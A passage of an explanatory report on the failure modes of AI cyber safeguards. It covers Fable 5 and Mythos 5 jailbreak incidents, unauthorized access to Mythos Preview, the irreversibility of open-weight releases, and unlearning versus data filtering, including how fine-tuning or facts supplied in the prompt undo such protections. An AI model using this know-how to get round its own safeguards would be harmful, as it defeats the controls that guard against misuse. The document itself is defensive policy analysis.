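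Fable 5 and Mythos 5 thus have the same underlying capability but different controls on it, like two pills that hold the same dose of a drug but release it differently. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) better than all but the most skilled human experts. If all of Fable 5's safeguards failed, its users would have roughly what the Glasswing partners have. Comparing a jailbroken Fable 5 with an ordinary Mythos 5 would measure what fraction of this capability the jailbreak released, but Anthropic's account of the June events doesn't include that comparison.

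Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits and breaking into a system to test it, are part of a security professional's normal work but equally useful to a criminal. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates.

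Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop everything in the first two groups. They also stop many requests in the third and some in the fourth, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company made this margin larger than in any earlier release, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also means that a jailbreak can succeed without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic classifies jailbreaks accordingly:

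| Kind of jailbreak | What it opens | Anthropic's view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests inside the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to cause harm |
| Narrow and harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Usually low to moderate |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | The most serious |

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic still knew of none on June 30. The company expects someone to find one eventually. The strongest attack in the study by Zhu and colleagues was universal and worked on three of Anthropic's older models, which is a reason to take that expectation seriously.

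Outsiders began testing Fable 5 at once. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a jailbreak claimed by Pliny the Liberator, an online pseudonym, who posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that the answers contained only general information that was already public, and that some had not come from Fable 5. It also said that talking a model out of its refusals does not switch off the classifiers, which run separately. If Anthropic is right, the refusals failed but the classifiers guarding the most dangerous abilities held, so very little capability became available. That judgment came from the company that sells the model, though, and it depends on what counts as a jailbreak.

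### The June 2026 suspension

A second finding had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

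On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that the order was a response to the jailbreak, which it described as narrow. It said that in the demonstration it had reviewed, Fable 5 found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments withdrew models over findings of this kind, developers could hardly release new ones.

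Further tests supported the company's description of what the jailbreak had produced. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. These particular answers would therefore have given an attacker nothing that weaker models did not already offer.

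That leaves open how far the same technique could have gone on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but comparing models on tasks that weak models can already do is a poor way to test that. The company's label of "minor" is also debatable, because it rests only on how easy the exploit was. Anthropic's list of safeguards puts exploit development in the high-risk group that the classifiers should block, so judged by the kind of task, at least one of the answers came from outside the safety margin.

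Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. Tom's Hardware confirms that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

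On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

The government said little in public about its reasons. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI. In the quoted remarks, he does not explain how much capability the government thought the jailbreak had released, or why the order covered Mythos 5, which few people could use and already had fewer safeguards.

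There is a reasonable argument for suspending a model before knowing how far its safeguards have failed. On June 12 nobody outside a few organisations could tell whether the Amazon finding was an isolated failure or the first sign of a general one, and a developer can restore a hosted model after switching it off. The FDA acted on Palladone before it knew of any patient harmed. But the FDA had a controlled trial showing how much drug Palladone released, while in June the government had, as far as Anthropic could tell, a report of one narrow technique. The suspension also took the model away from people who were using it to repair software.

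Independent observers mostly criticised the procedure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the lack of a set process for government approval the episode's most important lesson. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

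### A scale for severity

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and officials had no shared way of saying how bad a jailbreak was. After restoring access, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

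| Axis | What it measures | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
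| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for example if the developer cannot repair the weakness soon or if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

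The scale measures capability gain by comparing a jailbroken model with whatever else an attacker could use, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured depth by comparing it with the same model working normally. A jailbreak that preserves 98 percent of a model's performance still scores zero on the scale if free tools do the job equally well. The therapeutic index has a similar role for drugs.

Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have scored high, because no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw, even though the model's behaviour is identical.

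By the same rule, the Amazon finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could match it. Anthropic drafted the scale just after making that argument, so outside experts have good reason to examine the rule closely. One weakness is that scores are based on the outputs people have seen so far, so a broad jailbreak tested only on easy problems will score zero until someone tries it on a hard one. Assessors could reduce this risk by testing every new technique on a fixed set of hard tasks before scoring it.

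The rule also rates the same breach as less serious when freely available systems improve, even if the safeguard has not. This is correct as a measure of the extra danger from one breach, but it does not show whether the overall danger is rising.

### Outsiders with access to Mythos Preview

A failed access control can release more capability than most jailbreaks, because the intruder gets the same use of the model that its developer intended for trusted customers. Access controls on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, failed in this way in April 2026.

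Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7 and withheld it from general release because of what it could do. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that in testing it had discovered thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete exploits by morning. The company gave access to a dozen launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

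Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They reached it through an outside contractor's systems, with help from a member who had permission to work with Anthropic's models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so they almost certainly had access.

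Nobody has published a measurement of what the group could have done with the model. The group did not need to disguise its requests, so there was no jailbreak tax, and depth was presumably close to 1. Breadth depended on what the contractor's systems allowed, and those systems might have included classifiers or other limits. The breach may also have extended beyond one model. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's article at length, cites a source as saying that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Unlike a jailbreak, which normally affects only the model it is used on, one login can give access to several models.

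The group seems to have used very little of this. The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. According to the source, the group had entered no prompts about cybersecurity and had stuck to tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid Anthropic's notice. If so, fear of detection limited the harm after the access control failed. But the account comes from one anonymous person with an obvious reason to make the group look harmless, and other intruders might have accepted the risk of being detected.

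Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems or affected Anthropic's own. That statement does not address what the group asked the model to do. VKTR, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had ended the access or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. The group reportedly still had access on April 23, 16 days after the launch, when Fortune published *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

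David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen. Anthropic had approved a few dozen organisations, but Lindner estimated that thousands of people inside them probably had access. He also thought that China must already have got in, but the article gives no evidence for this. His claim that a leak was bound to happen is more persuasive. If each of 2,000 people had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in over some period, and their lapses were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 percent.

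## Why can an open-weight release not be undone?

The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview were using it on servers they did not control, so somebody could still lock them out. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer lock users out, because they can download the weights and run the model without the developer's servers.

### What a developer gives up

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how releasing a model's weights permanently removes controls that the developer of a hosted model has. That developer can detect and interrupt misuse, improve a safeguard when someone finds a weakness, decide who may use the model, and withdraw it.

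The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. The developer also gets no record of how a copy is used on a private machine. Classifiers and account bans only work if someone other than the user controls access to the model, and a person running a downloaded copy can leave the classifier out.

Refusal training is released as part of the weights, but users can often remove it with little effort. Once one person has done so, they can share the altered model so that others don't have to repeat the work.

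A developer cannot recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. A developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, and switch it on again later. A drug company can recall capsules still in warehouses, pharmacies and bathroom cabinets, but not those that patients have swallowed. The patient's body clears a swallowed dose, usually within days, whereas a downloaded model does not run out and its holder can use and copy it as often as they like.

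### Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI opened its model Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by July 27. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity within days and that the company had stopped accepting new subscriptions. Moonshot therefore had a commercial reason to publish the weights, since other companies could then run the model on their own machines.

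Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model before that date and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Its 41 vulnerabilities are all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent. The previous strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 percent.

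TechInformed explains that these scores include partial progress because ExploitBench grades 16 separate capabilities. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models achieved it for an average of 20.

In the other test, the institutes had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

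If one attempt in ten succeeds, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If it is 10 percent, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. A hosting company might notice 20 attempted attacks from one account, but nobody would be monitoring a copy of the model run privately.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no human defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately included a route through the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it initial access.

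K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores compare what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. Someone who could not break the safeguards on a leading US model might get more help from K3, even though K3 is weaker.

Moonshot published the weights on July 27. K3 already complied with requests for offensive work when it ran on Moonshot's servers, so the download gave an attacker little extra capability. No working barrier failed, so this was not a case of dose dumping. But Moonshot lost the chance to correct the problem. Before the release, it could have responded to the institutes' findings by adding a classifier or holding back the weights. Afterward, any new safeguard would apply only to the copies Moonshot ran itself.

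Outsiders could soon run K3 without Moonshot's involvement. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy that the testers hosted themselves. They found K3 particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

Hardware still limits who can do this. K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, which even at one byte each fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people will therefore use K3 through hosting companies, which governments can regulate. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that the US Commerce Department can bar American firms from hosting Chinese models, but that no ban can recall copies already downloaded. K3's licence also requires hosting businesses with annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Large companies will probably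 comply with such rules, but criminals with enough hardware to run K3 themselves have no reason to.

The hardware limit also weakens over time, as smaller models catch up with larger ones. *Open-weight models*, an overview of Epoch AI's research, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models' performance within a year.

### How far open models trail closed ones

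Several groups have estimated how long open models take to match closed ones. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated networks. It then looked for the earlier closed model with similar results. GLM-5.2, an open model published in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on the short tasks, a lag of about four months. On the networks, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of about seven months. AISI had found a longer lag of six to ten months in tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

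AISI is less confident in the network result because it is based on fewer tests, and because a model can stall from poor long-range planning as well as from a lack of cyber skill. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's, and compared its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Barry makes the comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* using Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

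*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

| Source and date | Open model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
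| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability, on a combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at publication, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at publication, 177 days on December 3 |

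The figures differ partly because cyber skill and general ability do not advance together. They also depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in a month without any change to the model, because no better open model had appeared. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match those jumps.

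A single test can make the lag look much shorter than it is. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about vulnerabilities, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 about two months earlier. Barry's broader index gives a lag roughly three times as long.

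Raschka notes that developers may also have had stronger models in private before they released them, which would make the closed developers' true lead longer than the measured lag. AISI may instead have slightly overestimated the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

Even the longer estimates are short compared with the time governments usually need to make rules. Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, less than six months after the US government suspended Fable 5, a model with the same level of general ability. A matching general score does not mean that Ergo is equally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but the comparison gives an idea of the pace.

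### What the lag gives defenders

The lag gives defenders of computer systems time to prepare, if they can use the best closed models in the meantime. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

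Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison of safeguards needs outside confirmation. Their view of the model's strength already has some outside support, since CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Finding a vulnerability helps only if someone repairs it and the repair reaches users before an attacker exploits the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this last stage with the Firefox browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes the code for a security fix before it ships the update. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using.

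GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took no more than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing. No provider's safeguards blocked the work. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early trials, and similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed another vulnerability that nobody had published, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after the team reported it.

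The experiment suggests that early access to a strong model can create a new risk for defenders who fix software slowly, because every published fix also reveals a flaw to attackers. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, so they have about 17 chances to ship fixes during a four-month lag, while equipment that its owner updates once a year may have none.

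Z.ai also gave defenders a short head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while chosen security partners evaluated the model. Defenders can repair a browser in two weeks, but probably not a power station. After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, a standard licence with very few conditions.

### The case for openness

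The arguments for and against open weights both start from the developer's loss of control. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential records to another company. It can adapt the model to its work, and the provider can't change or retire it. The June suspension of Fable 5 shows why this matters, since no company or government could have taken a downloaded model away from its users.

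Researchers need open weights as well. Some safety research examines a model's internal workings, which researchers cannot do by sending questions to a remote server. AISI says its Model Transparency team relies on such access for part of its work. Outsiders can also keep testing an open model long after its release without the developer's permission, and they can all test the same version.

Open models put pressure on prices. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 could both always solve, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use advertised prices, which may differ from the true costs of computing. Still, savings on this scale could make strong AI affordable for universities, small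 companies and poorer countries.

Defenders benefit from cheap, capable models too, especially those who would never be invited to a programme like Glasswing. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai and its Chinese security partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including more than 1,000 that posed a medium or high risk. Many had gone unnoticed for years. If only large companies had such tools, everyone else would have to wait for them to share the results.

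Closed models can fail too. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes a July 24 industry letter arguing that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and customers can misuse them. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview had already shown this in April. Relying on a few closed models also gives a few companies, and the governments that oversee them, a great deal of power over everyone else.

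Nvidia's published version of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla. By early August, Willison counted 235. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined although they mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic had not signed. Many of the signatories would profit from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI signed, and a commercial motive doesn't make the arguments wrong. A company can also support open weights in general and still worry about particular models. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with cyber skills close to the best available.

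### Counting only the added risk

Defenders of open weights often say that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do. This is the marginal-risk argument:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

The second term includes everything attackers could do anyway with search engines, existing software, other open models and jailbroken closed ones. It also includes what they could do with models that other developers are about to publish. If a rival will release an equally capable model in two months, publishing today adds at most two months of harm. The formula excludes harm that would have happened without the model, and it applies equally to closed models.

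In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who supports open models, defends a bold version of this view. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. Lambert argued that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden change. As evidence, Lambert cited the little public sign of unusual damage more than a month after the release of the weights of GLM-5.3, a model Lambert considered equally dangerous.

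A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people nicknamed Black October. On October 30 Lambert largely stood by the prediction but admitted being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also gave a good reason not to assume the worst, which is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the right website.

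Neither the lack of visible harm nor the rise in disclosures settles the dispute. Victims may take months to discover an intrusion, so five weeks without visible harm is weak evidence of safety. The rise in disclosures may also mean that defenders are finding flaws faster, and nobody has shown that open models caused it.

The marginal-risk argument depends on which model Kimi K3 is compared with. GLM-5.2 is the more useful comparison for judging what K3 changed for an ordinary attacker, who could freely download it. K3 scored 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completed six more steps on the simulated network. K3 added nothing beyond the best US models with their safeguards off, which did better on every test, but most attackers can't switch those safeguards off.

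Small additions can also add up to a large one. On ExploitBench, the top score among open models rose from 24 percent in June to 32 percent in July and 54.4 percent in August, although the last figure comes from press coverage of Z.ai's launch and the test conditions may have differed. A developer who compares each new model with the previous one may find only a modest increase each time. Because nobody can withdraw the previous model, the baseline for the next comparison can only rise. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks has the same weakness.

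The argument still holds for a single decision, because a developer whose model is no better than several existing open ones adds very little risk by publishing it. For a government deciding how to treat all such releases, the total change over a year is more relevant than the change from any one release.

### A model that gets better after release

Marginal risk is also hard to calculate because people may be using a modified version of the model six months after downloading it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot unveiled in October, as K3 with additional training. Moonshot took about three months to produce it. Anyone with enough computing power and skill could have trained the same published weights for their own purposes, including exploit development, at which K3 had mostly failed in July.

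A model can also become more useful to an attacker without further training. Ament and colleagues spent most of their money building a realistic environment and working out how to use GLM-5.3 in it. After that, each attack was cheap. A test run in the week of release cannot include tools built later, so its result is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the model will eventually do.

Hosted models have the same problem, but their developers can respond to new evidence. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of turning out to be seriously dangerous some months after release, and that it would then cause harm H each month. If the model is hosted, and its developer notices and withdraws it after one month, the expected harm is 0.05H. If the weights are public, the harm continues until defenders have adapted. If that takes two years, the expected harm is 1.2H, which is 24 times as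 large.

Publication is still the better choice in this example if its extra benefits over the two years are worth more than 1.15H, or about 5 percent of H per month. The numbers are invented to illustrate what the decision depends on. H is small for a model that could at worst help with spam, so the benefits of openness easily outweigh it. If a model is close to being able to attack a power grid, H could be so large that even a 1 percent chance of that harm is too much. Delay is valuable in the cases between these, because it gives up a few months of benefits but may reveal which kind of model it is.

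Defenders also need more time against some dangers than others. A software company can fix a vulnerability for all its users, which makes the exploit useless, but protecting people against a new pathogen may take far longer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks. The model refused none of the test's biology requests, even though they could have had harmful uses. Evidence that the world coped with an open model's hacking skills is therefore a poor guide to how it would cope with a model that could help make a biological weapon.

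Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can at least test the model as people could use it after release, by removing the refusals, giving testers good tools and letting them train it further on dangerous tasks. If the resulting model is too dangerous, adding a classifier won't help, because users can remove it. The developer has to change what the weights contain or keep them private.

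## Can a dangerous capability be left out of the model?

Capability removal, unlike refusal training, classifiers and access controls, leaves less in the model for a failure to release. The amount that one failure sets free is roughly

capability released = released fraction × dangerous capability in the weights

If the last term is close to zero, a jailbreak, a stolen login or a fine-tuned copy would release almost nothing, whether the released fraction is 0.05 or 1. This protection could also remain after the weights are published, when users control everything else.

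A developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, concentrate it in one part of the network and then delete that part, or try to erase it from a finished model. Filtering has worked best so far, but mostly for facts about biology and in small models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model, kept most of its hacking skill after its developer filtered the data.

### Erasing knowledge after training

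In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model a little further so that it loses one kind of knowledge and keeps the rest. This costs far less than training a new model.

One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, works on the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while a network processes text. The developer collects harmful texts for the model to forget and ordinary texts for it to retain. Small add-on modules at several layers then learn to meet two goals:

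| Kind of text | Goal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Keep h′ close to h | The model behaves as before |
| Harmful | Bring the cosine of the angle between h and h′ to 0 | The new activation is at right angles to the old one, so later layers can't read the information in it |

Here h is the activation a text produces in the original model, and h′ is the activation it produces in the altered model. A refinement, latent adversarial training, adds an automated attacker. The attacker disturbs the activations to bring back the unwanted behaviour, while the developer trains the model to resist.

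These methods often appear to work until someone trains the model again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier work and concludes that attackers can consistently undo such protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.) Unlearning is also hard to evaluate and can damage abilities that the developer wanted to keep.

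The likely explanation, as with refusal training, is that most unlearning covers the ability without removing it, like adding another coating to a tablet that holds the same amount of drug. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" and that further training on a related task quickly revives the ability underneath.

Wrong answers to dangerous questions are poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. A better test is how much training the model needs before it answers correctly.

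### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford applied this test to language models they had trained from scratch on data without text about biology relevant to weapons. They tried to teach the models the missing knowledge.

Their filter had two stages, because checking every document closely would take too much compute. They had a language model draw up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training data.

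A small classifier could then score the remaining documents and reject any above a set threshold. The team had trained it on 198,184 examples, including dangerous biology, harmless biology and general text. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train a model.

The team made two versions of the filtered data. Training used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then 50 billion tokens with more specialised and instructive material.

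| Training stage | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 billion tokens | Key terms only: removes 8.42% of documents | The same |
| Last 50 billion tokens | Key terms only: removes 9.36% | Key terms, then the classifier: removes 4.96% |

In the last stage, the classifier approved 47 percent of the documents that the key terms had flagged. By its standard, these documents were harmless science that the key-term filter threw away.

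Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. The team trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half the questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, because the team wasn't trying to build competitive models. WMDP-Bio is a public test of knowledge that is close to dangerous biology but fairly harmless in itself.

Random guessing on its four-option questions should score 25 percent, but the team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. To measure knowledge instead of test-taking, the team made two stricter versions. The first kept only the 868 questions that three other language models could not answer from the options alone. The second had 1,076 questions and, instead of showing the options together, measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

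The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but slightly above models with circuit breaking. The team saw no loss of ability in 53 non-biology subjects or in tests of reading, common sense and everyday physical reasoning, but these results don't rule out a loss that would matter to a biologist.

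### Trying to teach the knowledge back

For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the key terms. They made two passes through the documents, which took about 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to the attack throughout. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training.

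The two approaches failed in different places:

| Test or attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on weapons-related biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way far sooner |
| Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text | No change | Quickly stops working |
| Automatically generated attack prompts | Better on average | Worse on average |
| A prompt with 16 solved examples | Weaker | Stronger |
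| The answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Retraining, with the answer also supplied | Fails | Fails |

The result for harmless text may matter most in practice, because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents. They could accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge in a model protected by circuit breaking, but not in the model trained on filtered data, which had never learned it.

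Combining the two methods made the models more resistant to solved examples and to direct interference with their activations. It added little against retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, which would cost roughly $140 if each chip rented for $4 an hour. At that price, anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands.

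Good training data is a bigger obstacle. The WMDP tests and documents, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to create, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. An attacker would need text about methods that really work, and people who could recognise it. Nobody knows how much of this text it would take, so the 300-million-token figure applies to one set of documents and is not a general safety margin.

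The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false biology. It had another AI model rewrite the scientific documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training. This did not help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

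### When the prompt contains the missing facts

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if someone supplies it in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, much as an inactive prodrug starts to work once the body's enzymes act on it. Circuit breaking prevented this because it interferes with how the model processes the topic, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both supplied the information and retrained the model.

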